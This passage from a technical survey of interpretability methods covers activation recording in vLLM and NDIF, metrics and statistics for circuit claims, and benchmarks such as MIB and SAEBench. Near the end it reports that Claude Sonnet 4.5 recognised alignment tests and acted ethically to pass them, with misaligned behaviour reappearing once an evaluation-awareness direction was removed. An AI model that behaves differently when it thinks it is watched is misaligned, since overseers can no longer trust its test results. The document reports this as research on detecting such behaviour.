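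vLLM can run faster by capturing a sequence of GPU operations once, as a CUDA graph, and replaying it without running the Python code again. Ordinary hooks are Python code, so they don't run during the replay. Undercurrent requires users to turn CUDA graphs off, while Ko and colleagues build the recording of internals into the graph.

*Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) describes how running statistics can go wrong inside such graphs. If the program keeps its sums on the GPU but counts tokens in Python, the count freezes while the sums keep growing. An activation that averages 0.5 over 10,000 tokens would appear to average 50 if the count stopped at 100. Sampling one call in 64 to save time recorded nothing during an entire workload, because the graphs that ran had been built without the probe. Recording at the full rate cut throughput by 52.8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

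Data can also go missing when recording is slower than generation. In one of Khatri's tests, a probe took about twice as long per token as the model. Undercurrent lost about half of the 1,008 activations when it dropped those the probe couldn't keep up with. One setting keeps the latest activations and another keeps the earliest, so the loss isn't random. Making the model wait for the probe preserved all 1,008 but reduced throughput by 53%. Dropping some data may be better for a live service, but a research dataset should be complete.

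vLLM has had its own recording feature since version 0.18.0. It builds on an existing channel that passes activations to a small draft model, which guesses upcoming tokens to speed up generation. The feature puts a dummy in the draft model's place and saves what the dummy receives. Four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model take 268 MB for a text of about 8,000 tokens. Only prompt tokens are saved, so recording a generated answer requires submitting it again as part of a prompt.

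ProjectDMX's alternative, DMI, also records during generation and covers more parts of the model. In the developers' own comparison on Qwen3-4B, it recorded about 13 times as much data per token. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) explains that DMI copies activations to a buffer on the GPU. A separate process then moves them to the computer's main memory while the model keeps running.

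### Checks that catch these errors

The most useful check is to record the same text with a slower, simpler program and compare the results. Before each release of Undercurrent, Khatri builds a tiny Llama and a tiny GPT-2 with random weights and runs each in both Transformers and vLLM. The residual streams in the first and last layers have to match at every token, with a relative error of at most 0.001. Saving the feed-forward output instead of the residual stream would give a relative error of around 1, so the test would catch that mistake. Version 0.1.0 passed on one type of GPU with vLLM 0.28.0. But tests on tiny models in 32-bit precision can't reveal every problem of a large model, so users should repeat the comparison on a few texts with their own model.

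Other checks need no second program:

- Compare the number of saved rows with the number of tokens that the model should have processed. This exposes frozen counters, dropped data and probes that never ran.
- Save the token IDs with the activations, as vLLM's feature does, and check that they spell out the original text.
- Record a text alone and again among many other requests. If the two recordings differ by more than rounding error, rows from different requests may have been mixed up.
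- In a standard architecture, subtract the stream before a layer from the stream after it. The difference should equal the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs.
- Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to the last layer's activations, and compare the result with the model's logits. vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* page notes that the feature saves the last layer without this normalisation, so anyone who skips that step will get the wrong logits from a correct recording.

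Software updates can break the code that records a model's internals. Undercurrent relies on undocumented parts of vLLM, so it accepts only the versions it was tested with and raises an error if a layer returns something unexpected.

### Recording across several GPUs

If the model fits on one GPU, it is simple to use several, because each can load its own copy and process a different share of the texts. Balasubramanian and Feizi collected their activations this way. Their database sometimes stalled under the load, which could have caused texts to be lost unnoticed, so each process saved failed batches to disk and added them later.

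Models too large for one GPU have to be split across several. Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among the GPUs, so each GPU computes some of the heads and neurons, and the GPUs then add up their partial results. A hook that runs before this addition saves only one GPU's share of a block's output, while one that runs afterwards on four GPUs may save four identical copies. Comparing recordings of a smaller model run on one GPU and split across several will reveal either mistake.

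In *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026) record activations from models of up to 70 billion parameters on four GPUs during text generation. For 1,500 tokens in a model with 80 layers and 8,192 dimensions, saving one kind of activation takes 1.97 GB, and saving all three kinds (attention, feed-forward and layer outputs) takes about 5.9 GB. They apply the logit lens only after generation and keep just the top few tokens from each reading. Storing a score for every token in the vocabulary would take far more memory than storing the activations.

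Support for models split across GPUs still varies. vLLM's own feature works across the GPUs of a single machine. Khatri has validated Undercurrent with only one model process, and the tool won't run with more unless the user overrides the check.

### Shared models and shared recordings

Many researchers can't run the largest open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about 1 TB of GPU memory just to load. NDIF, the remote service that accepts NNsight experiments, keeps a set of open models loaded for many users to share. Users' code runs next to the model, and NDIF sends back only the values they ask to save. This can greatly reduce downloads for large datasets. For a million tokens, the activations from one layer of the 4,096-dimensional model take up 8.2 GB, but one probe score per token takes up only 2 MB. Users can also keep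 intermediate values on the server between runs. The main restriction is that NDIF hosts a predefined set of models.

Researchers can also share finished results. Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller (2021), in *THERMOSTAT*, published more than 200,000 attributions that had taken over 10,000 GPU hours to compute. They applied five methods, including LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion, to classifiers such as BERT on four datasets of reviews, news and sentence pairs. With the attributions already computed, comparing methods takes a few lines of code. For BERT, the rank correlation between LIME and integrated gradients was 0.10 on one dataset and 0.03 on another, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Each version of the collection includes the settings used, which is essential because LIME's attributions depend on them. But the collection covers only classifiers from that period, so researchers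 can't use it to explain newer models.

Balasubramanian and Feizi's 26 million activations are more flexible because they can be used with different methods. They come from about 3,900 documents in the Pile, and each is stored with the text around its token. Their system, HARP, gives a language model an unknown activation and lets it search the stored activations for similar ones. If the matching texts are all about music, for example, the language model averages their activations to get a music direction, removes that direction from the unknown activation, and searches again to find what else the activation contains. Before each search, HARP removes the ten directions along which activations vary most, which would otherwise produce uninformative matches.

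Searching a collection like this can only find what its texts contain. HARP did badly at first on summaries of US legislation because the database had few legal documents. Adding a small set of them fixed the problem without training, whereas a sparse autoencoder would have needed retraining.

### Closed models

None of these tools lets outsiders record the internals of Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini. Recording requires the weights or a service that returns activations, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that commercial interfaces provide neither activations nor gradients. The companies' own researchers have access, which is why nearly all the findings about Claude in earlier sections come from Anthropic. Outsiders can often repeat the method on an open model, as with natural language autoencoders on Gemma and Qwen, but they can't check the original result.

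A company's open models are a partial substitute for its closed ones. Google DeepMind's two Gemma Scope releases let anyone study Gemma in detail, but the findings may not hold for Gemini.

A company could also let outsiders run experiments without giving them the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues cite Bucknall and Trager's call for this kind of structured access, and designed NDIF's software so that a commercial provider could use it too. The provider would still have to decide which values may leave its servers, because activations can reveal information about the model and its users' text. NDIF itself offers such access only to open models.

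## How should claims about a model's internals be scored across a dataset?

A researcher who ablates a group of neurons on thousands of prompts gets one effect per prompt and has to summarise them in a few scores. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for this: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. They think a good method should do well on all five.

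Their formulas share some notation. $S$ is the set of parts under study, such as a few neurons or heads. $B$ is a behaviour, represented by a collection of prompts $x$, and $M$ measures it, for example by the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". If $M(x)$ is the result of the ordinary run and $M(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h})$ the result with replacement activations $\tilde h$ in $S$, the effect on one prompt is

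$$s(S,x) = M(x) - M(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h})$$

### The formulas and where they break

Attribution faithfulness is the match between the importance $a(S,x)$ that a method assigns and the effect that an intervention produces:

$$\text{effect agreement} = \mathrm{corr}_{x \sim B}\big(a(S,x),\, s(S,x)\big)$$

A correlation ignores scale, so scores of 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with effects of 10, 20 and 30. Also reporting the average absolute difference between score and effect, $|a(S,x) - s(S,x)|$, shows this difference in scale. The correlation is undefined if the effect is the same on every prompt.

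Another faithfulness score measures how much of a behaviour moves from prompt $x_2$ to prompt $x_1$ when the researcher patches in $S$:

$$\text{recovery} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{M(x_{1,\,S \leftarrow h_S(x_2)}) - M(x_1)}{M(x_2) - M(x_1)}\right]$$

Averaging the recovery score across pairs is unreliable when the two prompts in a pair give nearly the same result, because the score divides by the gap between them. Suppose patching recovers half the gap on 99 pairs. On one more pair, the gap is only 0.01 and patching changes the output by 0.5, so the recovery is 50. The average over all 100 pairs is 0.995, which looks like nearly full recovery. Barez and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a newer version of the score that stays between 0 and 1.

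Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified parts account for. For a method that rebuilds activations, such as a sparse autoencoder, one measure is loss recovery:

$$\text{loss recovery} = \frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuilt}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{original}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ablated}}}$$

If a model's loss is 3.0 normally, 3.5 with activations rebuilt by an autoencoder and 8.0 with activations set to zero, loss recovery is 0.9. If replacing the activations with their mean raises the loss only to 4.0, the same autoencoder scores 0.5 against that baseline. When ablating the layer barely changes the loss, the denominator is near zero and the score can take almost any value.

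Coverage is the share of prompts on which the parts have an effect of at least some size $\tau$:

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\big[\mathbb{1}(|s(S,x)| \ge \tau)\big]$$

It depends on $\tau$, which the researcher has to choose, and it counts effects in the wrong direction as well as the right one.

Stability means getting the same result with other random seeds, settings or wordings. For seeds, Barez and colleagues average the similarity between every pair of runs. For settings, they divide the range of results by their mean. If results run from −0.5 to 0.5 with a mean of 0.02, this gives a sensitivity of 50, which says more about the mean than about the method. For paraphrases $x'$ of each prompt, they use

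$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim B}\left[1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}_{x'}[s(S,x')]}{\mathbb{E}_{x'}[s(S,x')^2]}\right]$$

The stability score is 1 if every paraphrase shows the same effect, but it is undefined (zero divided by zero) on prompts where the effect is always zero. Stability is also easy to fake. Wu and colleagues check faithfulness too, because a method could get perfect overlap between runs by returning the same circuit for every task.

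Causal validity has three parts. With $\bar S$ for everything outside $S$,

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(x_{S \leftarrow \tilde h})]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[M(x_{\bar S \leftarrow \tilde h})]}{\mathbb{E}[M(x)]}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

where $s(S,B)$ is the average effect on a behaviour, and the sum covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours.

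Necessity is too low when other parts compensate. In the Murano reproduction, the three name movers get a necessity of −0.01, although they contribute most in the ordinary run. Sufficiency has no correction for guessing. If $M$ is accuracy at choosing between two names and the model is always right, a circuit that chooses at random gets a sufficiency of 0.5. Specificity depends on the choice of controls and can be high for a part that does almost nothing. An effect of 0.01 on the target and 0.001 on the only control gives a specificity of 0.91. A disruptive part can also look specific, because effects of +10 and −10 on different prompts of a control behaviour cancel in the average.

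For human interpretability, Barez and colleagues measure how much an explanation helps people:

$$\text{utility} = P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{explanation}) - P(\text{correct prediction} \mid \text{no explanation})$$

They suggest a similar difference for fixing errors, and a score for how much people agree on what an explanation means. Agreement is the weakest of the three measures because people can agree on a wrong explanation. Such studies are expensive, and an explanation that helps a specialist may not help anyone else.

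### A mean of 0.5 from 5% of the prompts

Suppose ablating one part of a model changes the output by 10 on 50 of 1,000 prompts and by 0 on the rest, while ablating another part changes it by 0.5 on all 1,000. The mean effect is 0.5 in both cases. Coverage, the share of prompts where the effect reaches a given threshold, is 5% for the first part and 100% for the second at a threshold of 0.5. Unlike the mean, it distinguishes a large effect on a few prompts from a small effect on all of them.

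A significance test doesn't distinguish the cases. In the first, the standard deviation is about 2.2, so a 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.36 to 0.64, well above zero.

*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a forum note, describes two real cases of this. Its author and a colleague found a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the Mary-and-John task when they averaged over all the sentences, but it was involved in only one of the two variants, the one where the repeated name comes first. In work on steering vectors, the average effect rose smoothly with the strength of the vector, but a significant fraction of examples moved in the opposite direction. Coverage would have exposed the first case but could have missed the second, so it helps to report the share of prompts with the wrong sign as well.

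The author recommends reporting the variance next to the mean, but warns that testing many possible reasons for the variance, or dropping prompts until it shrinks, looks like p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one seems to work. Choosing subgroups in advance, for example by sentence template or length, avoids most of this problem.

### Confidence intervals, baselines and 458,752 neurons

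Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in total. If a researcher tests every neuron and keeps those with a p-value below 0.01, about 4,600 would pass by chance even if none had any effect. If 5,000 pass, about nine in ten are probably false positives.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive at 5%, each neuron would need a p-value below about 0.0000001. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the neurons kept, which is usually what matters for a shortlist. A third option is to pick the 100 strongest neurons on one set of prompts and test only those on a fresh set, with a threshold of 0.05/100, or 0.0005.

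Testing on fresh prompts is essential because it avoids the bias introduced by selecting the strongest neuron. Even if none of 458,752 neurons has an effect, the strongest will typically appear nearly five standard errors from zero on the prompts used to find it.

A bootstrap is a convenient way to get confidence intervals. The researcher draws prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the score, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. Each draw needs to be a whole text, because tokens from the same text are not independent. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two circuits by resampling prompts while keeping both circuits' results on each prompt together. This removes the variation caused by some prompts being harder than others.

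An effect also needs a baseline, since removing enough of any model damages it. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing against random parts of equal size when testing both necessity and sufficiency. If ablating 20 chosen neurons does more damage than ablating any of 999 random sets of 20, the p-value is 1/1,000. The random neurons should come from the same layers and be active about as often, because removing neurons that are inactive on the test prompts has no effect.

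### MIB

Researchers used to score each new method on tasks of their own choosing, so results were hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a shared benchmark with two tracks. It uses four tasks (the Mary-and-John sentences, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions) and four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. It also has a private test set, which makes it harder to tune a method to the answers. For the Mary-and-John task, this set contains new names and objects.

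In the circuit track, a method ranks the model's parts or the connections between them. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked share $k$ and patches everything else with activations from a fixed second prompt. With $m$ for the logit difference between the two prompts' answers, $\mathcal N$ for the full model and $\varnothing$ for the model with everything patched, a circuit's faithfulness is

$$f(\mathcal C) = \frac{m(\mathcal C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

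MIB measures this at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% and summarises the curve in two ways:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(\mathcal C_k)|\,dk$$

CPR is high when a circuit strongly favours the right answer, while CMD is zero when the circuit favours it exactly as much as the full model does. Neither metric compares the circuit with a known correct one, because nobody knows the correct circuit for a real model.

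*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents the current leading method, Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr). At each training step, MAttr picks a random circuit size, patches the parts ranked too low to fit, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. Its average CPR on the private test set is 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up.

A perfect copy of the model would score 1. The logit difference has no upper limit, so a circuit can score above 1 by favouring the right answer far more than the model does, for instance by leaving out parts that oppose it. If we capped faithfulness at 1, no method's CPR could exceed 1, so most of MAttr's lead must come from this overshoot. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which presents a rival method, splits the scores in this way, but also reports that MAttr's curve climbs slightly faster than its own method's.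 Arora and colleagues point out the overshoot problem themselves. They add that CPR gives little weight to small circuits, since sizes up to 2% make up only 2% of the area, and that a random ranking scores about 0.25. MAttr also does well on their alternative score, compactness, which counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer and uses a logarithmic scale for size.

Several methods score close to the ideal CMD of zero on the Mary-and-John sentences. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that an entry that resampled the training data and dropped connections whose effect changed sign scored 0.02 on GPT-2. The same entry scored 0.45 for Llama on the colour questions, where plain edge attribution patching scored 0.09. They conclude that no method is a clear winner.

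The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable, and it scores the method against a known answer. To get that answer, Mueller and colleagues write a small algorithm for the task and run it with one variable changed. For 17 + 25, the algorithm carries a one and outputs 42. Replacing that carry with the zero from 30 + 47 changes the output to 32. The method under test proposes which part of the model's activation stores the carry. It passes on this pair of prompts if replacing that part with its value from 30 + 47 makes the model answer 32 too. The score is the percentage of prompt pairs on which the method passes.

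These results are for Llama 3.1 8B at each method's best layer. The last column comes from a version of RAVEL included in this track.

| Method | Answer position, colour questions | Carry, addition | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 91 | 65 | 83 |
| DAS with a nonlinear network | 94 | not given | 89 |
| PSI | 91 | 64 | below DAS |
| Selected plain dimensions | 73 | 58 | 80 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 65 | 55 | 72 |
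| Whole activation | 68 | 45 | 62 |
| Random subspace | 33 | 26 | not given |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a set of directions by training on the expected answers. The two selection methods also train on those answers, but they can only choose among existing dimensions or features. The autoencoder features did no better than the model's plain dimensions. The nonlinear version scores highest but has the weakest interpretation. Sutter and colleagues proved that such methods can find variables the model doesn't have, and Arad and colleagues warn about this.

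*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) introduces PSI. The researcher lists the possible answers rather than specifying an algorithm, and the model's own probabilities supply the target. With equal data and training, PSI performs about as well as DAS.

If the aim is to explain the model, its own answer is a better target than the correct one, and the difference matters most where the model is wrong. MIB leaves out prompts that the model answers incorrectly, but Muratore and Mathis kept them in an experiment on science questions. In that experiment, swapping the subspace should transfer the model's answer from one question to another. On 111 pairs where that answer was wrong, a subspace trained on the model's own probabilities transferred it 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for one trained on the correct answers.

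### RAVEL

RAVEL (2024) tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing the others. For example, if a researcher moves the country features from Tokyo to Paris, the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. According to *AbsTopK* (2025), the dataset covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has 400 to 800 examples, four to six attributes and 30 to 90 prompt templates. The correct answers come from known facts.

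The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The final score is their average. An intervention that does nothing scores 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, so its final score is 0.5. An intervention that changes every fact also gets 0.5. A score of 0.7 is therefore only 0.2 higher than the score of either of these trivial interventions.

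In MIB's version, the best results on Llama are 89% for a city's continent, 79% for its country and 79% for its language, all from nonlinear extensions of DAS. Plain DAS gets 83%, 64% and 70%, respectively.

### SAEBench

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies only to sparse autoencoders. It combines eight tests: loss recovery, automatic labelling, probing with a few features, absorption, RAVEL, unlearning, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). SCR and TPP delete features to see which concepts a probe can no longer detect. Most of the right answers come from labelled datasets, such as biographies marked with the person's profession.

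The Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns concepts at several levels of generality at once, was the best architecture overall. In the usual range of sparsity, it scored highest on five of the eight tests, though it reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other architectures. *C²R* (2026) likewise reports less absorption and splitting but worse reconstruction.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, has since audited the suite, which Chanin helped to create. The audit scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those scores, two autoencoders with one score each need to differ by about

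$$t_{0.025,\,4} \cdot s\sqrt 2 \approx 3.93\,s$$

before the difference means much.

| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, final score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 500 features deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 features deleted | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the difference would have to be almost as large as the score itself. With 500 features deleted, SCR and TPP scores also fell as training went on, as if training made an autoencoder worse. Chanin advises against using either metric. Without them, Matryoshka autoencoders still lead on three of the five tests where they had scored best, which are absorption, RAVEL and probing.

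These thresholds cover only the noise in scoring one trained autoencoder. Showing that a method is better also requires training it several times. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), RAVEL scores for five training runs on the same model and layer had a standard deviation of 0.009, compared with 0.001 when Chanin scored one autoencoder repeatedly. By the same formula, the threshold for comparing two single runs would be about 0.035. Chanin also compared four similar Matryoshka variants, using three training seeds for each. On about nine of the scores, a different variant scored highest with each seed.

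### Models with known internals

All these benchmarks would be easier to trust if researchers knew how the model works, which they can ensure by building a model around a known mechanism. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve the Mary-and-John task with a circuit they had specified, then used AUROC to score how well each method ranked the circuit's connections above all others.

The best method, a version of EAP-IG, scored 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.44. Patching each connection one at a time, which the other methods only approximate, scored 0.28. This may be partly because it is slow and so was run on fewer examples. It also measures each connection separately, and those measurements may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

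Geng and colleagues tested whether circuits with higher faithfulness scores also do better on new prompts. They used ten small models with known circuits and four tasks in ordinary language models, and made rival circuits of equal size by replacing some parts of the known circuit with others. They scored faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. On 100 other prompts, always using resampling ablation, they counted how often each circuit gave the model's answer or, in a task about years, a valid one.

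Scores based on ablation often rank the worse of two circuits higher. On the year task, where the model has to complete a year with a later one, this happened in 4.4% of pairs with resampling ablation and 53.4% with zero ablation. On the four ordinary tasks, it happened in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs of circuits from automated methods, even with resampling. The cause seems to be that the circuit has to run on unnatural inputs from the ablated parts. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 persistent cases, 96 of the wrong rankings reversed. Their standard for the better circuit is itself an ablation test, so it isn't definitive. Still, on the year task, the circuits wrongly ranked higher under zero ablation gave a valid later year about 25 percentage points less often than the circuits ranked below them, which is too large a difference to attribute to noise.

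*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tests sparse autoencoders on artificial activations generated from known features, with overlaps and hierarchies like those researchers expect in real models. Chanin's audit used 16,384 such features to check the scores. Probing scores mostly rose with the autoencoder's true quality, with correlations of up to 0.87. SCR's correlation with true quality was −0.64 when 500 features were deleted. Even with only ten deleted, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones.

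Artificial activations are generated on the assumption that every feature is a direction, which may not hold in a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat the benchmark as a lower bound. An autoencoder that fails it is very unlikely to work on a language model, though passing doesn't guarantee success.

### Objections and replies

Most of these benchmarks cover few tasks, and results on them may not carry over. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for example, a GPT-2 circuit found on Mary-and-John sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. The circuit was poor even on the two-person sentences, so better circuits might transfer better. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that tests with labels examine only a fraction of an autoencoder's features. MIB and SAEBench are best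 defended as ways to compare methods. Any particular finding still needs its own tests on the data it is about.

Several different explanations can pass the same test. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran three related methods on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. All three circuits scored a perfect 1.00 on a patching test, but they scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22 when everything outside the circuit was set to zero. The circuit that scored 0.22 shared the most heads with the one Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites a similar result, in which no single combination of ablation method and metric fully recovered the hand-traced circuit. Muratore and Mathis say that a subspace that passes the swapping test need not be unique and can affect the output by an unrelated route.

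One response is to make a weaker claim, such as "This circuit is enough to produce the answer on these prompts", which can be true of several circuits at once. Another is to look for prompts on which the rival explanations lead to different predictions. Muratore and Mathis did this with their subspace for the position of the right answer, which they had trained on questions with letter labels. When they copied its contents from a question with digit labels into one with letters, the model chose the matching position on at least 92% of pairs. When the receiving question had digits, it did so on less than half, although the model answers such questions well. So the subspace carries the position in both formats, but the model also uses something else when the labels are digits, which the original test could not have shown.

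*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026), a formal study of sparse autoencoders and transcoders for five families of models, questions whether testing on samples can ever establish faithfulness. In one example, the strongest features on a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned pathogens, but after a paraphrase they concerned workplace culture. In the worst layer, replacing a single word with a synonym left an overlap between the 20 strongest features before and after of 0.27 for a GPT-2 autoencoder and 0.62 for a Gemma 2 2B autoencoder. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, the overlap was 0.05 and 0.33. These figures come from a search, which finds only the bad cases it tries, so the true worst-case overlap could be lower.

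Ladner and Althoff used a verifier, a program that proves an upper limit on the error for every point in a region around a sentence. On GPT-2, both the proven limits and the largest errors they actually found were higher in later layers, so the verifier overestimating the error doesn't explain the trend.

Training an autoencoder with the verifier in the loop is a partial remedy. It cut the proven limit on the error by about 90% but hardly helped with the features, since only two or three of the top 20 were guaranteed to survive. Some of that instability comes from the model, which changed its own next-token prediction on 21% of the one-word replacements. The regions also include mixtures of word embeddings that correspond to no text, so the guarantees may be too pessimistic. The verifier also can't yet handle a whole language model at once. A good average on ordinary text doesn't show how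 an autoencoder will do on deliberately chosen text, which matters if someone wants to use its features to screen harmful requests.

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose someone claims that 20 particular neurons in Llama 3.1 8B help it choose plural verbs after plural subjects. These steps expand the outline that Barez and colleagues recommend.

1. Write down the claim, the kinds of text it covers, the measure (such as the logit difference between "are" and "is"), the threshold $\tau$, and the result that would count against it.
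2. Divide the texts into one set for finding the neurons and another for testing them. Keep all versions of a sentence in the same set, and reserve at least one template and one source of natural text for testing only.
3. Choose the 20 neurons using only the first set, and record how many neurons and settings you tried.
4. Ablate the neurons on the test set. Report the mean effect with a bootstrap interval, the standard deviation, the coverage, and the share of prompts that moved the wrong way, for each template separately.
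5. Ablate 999 random sets of 20 neurons from the same layers, matched for how often they are active, and report where the chosen set ranks.
6. Keep the 20 neurons and ablate the others in those layers to test sufficiency. Then measure the effect of ablating the 20 on behaviours chosen in advance, such as singular verbs, pronouns and ordinary next-token prediction.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with a different replacement value and with paraphrases, and repeat the search in step 3 with new seeds. If the effect disappears, say so in the claim.
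8. Think of the best rival explanation, for example that the neurons respond to any word ending in "s". Write prompts on which the two explanations disagree, such as "The children" and "The bus", and run them.
9. Have people predict the effect of the ablation on new sentences, with and without the explanation.
10. Correct the p-values for the number of tests, and publish the effect on every prompt along with the failures.

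## Do these tools beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

A claim about 20 neurons can pass every step of that protocol without helping anyone detect harmful prompts or find out why a model misbehaves. These tasks can usually be done with a simpler method, such as a prompt, a linear probe or reading what the model writes. Researchers published several direct comparisons in 2025, and sparse autoencoders did badly in the best known of them.

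### AxBench

Wu, Arora and others released AxBench in January 2025 to compare methods for concept detection (deciding whether a text contains a concept) and steering (making a model's output express a concept). They took 500 concepts at a time from the labels of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and had a language model write texts with and without each concept.

For steering, Gemma answered ordinary instructions while each method pushed it towards a concept. A judge model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept ($c$), followed the instruction ($i$) and read fluently ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

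$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

It is zero if any rating is zero. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5, while a fluent, obedient answer that ignores the concept scores nothing. These are averages over two layers in each of two models:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoReFT, a small trained edit to the activations | not given | 0.74 |
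| ReFT-r1, one trained direction | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled texts | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Word counts, no activations | 0.91 | not applicable |

Subtracting one average from another takes almost no computation, and it beat the autoencoders at both detecting concepts and steering. Even counting words detected concepts better than an autoencoder feature chosen by its label. Prompting was the best way to steer by a wide margin. A direction can be excellent for detecting a concept but nearly useless for producing it, as the table shows for the linear probe.

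The comparison puts autoencoders at some disadvantage, because most of the other methods learned each concept from labelled texts, whereas the autoencoder had only its automatic label, which may be wrong. Choosing the feature with labelled texts fixed most of the problem for detection but didn't help steering. Later in 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued that the wrong features were being chosen, because the features that respond to a concept are rarely the ones that make the model express it. When they kept only features with a strong effect on the output, steering scores rose two- to threefold. This made autoencoders competitive with some of the trained methods, but still well behind prompting.

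### Google DeepMind's harmful-prompt test

In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result on detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) unlike those in the training data. The team expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar prompts.

Classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe on the raw activations, which was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. The research team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

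Probes don't always transfer as well as this one, which had a near-perfect score. David and colleagues' probes for malicious prompts, for example, lost much of their accuracy on datasets left out of training. But the prediction was about the advantage of interpretable features over a plain probe, and they had none on this task.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) criticize how they had measured their own progress. They spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity in autoencoders, without knowing how much error was acceptable or what a lower error would make possible. They say they learned far more from trying autoencoders on tasks, including unlearning (making a model forget something), where results were also poor.

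Plain probes have moved closer to everyday use. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently published designs for production-ready probes in the same month. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running a service because it uses activations the model has already computed, whereas checking every query with a second language model can double that cost.

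### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5

Prompting helps less when the problem is that the model recognises that it is being tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

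Nanda and colleagues use this case to argue for working with internals, but with simple methods. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features did not beat it. They say the main difficulty is showing that the behaviour changed because the model stopped suspecting a test, rather than because the edit disturbed something else.

### Finding what nobody thought to look for

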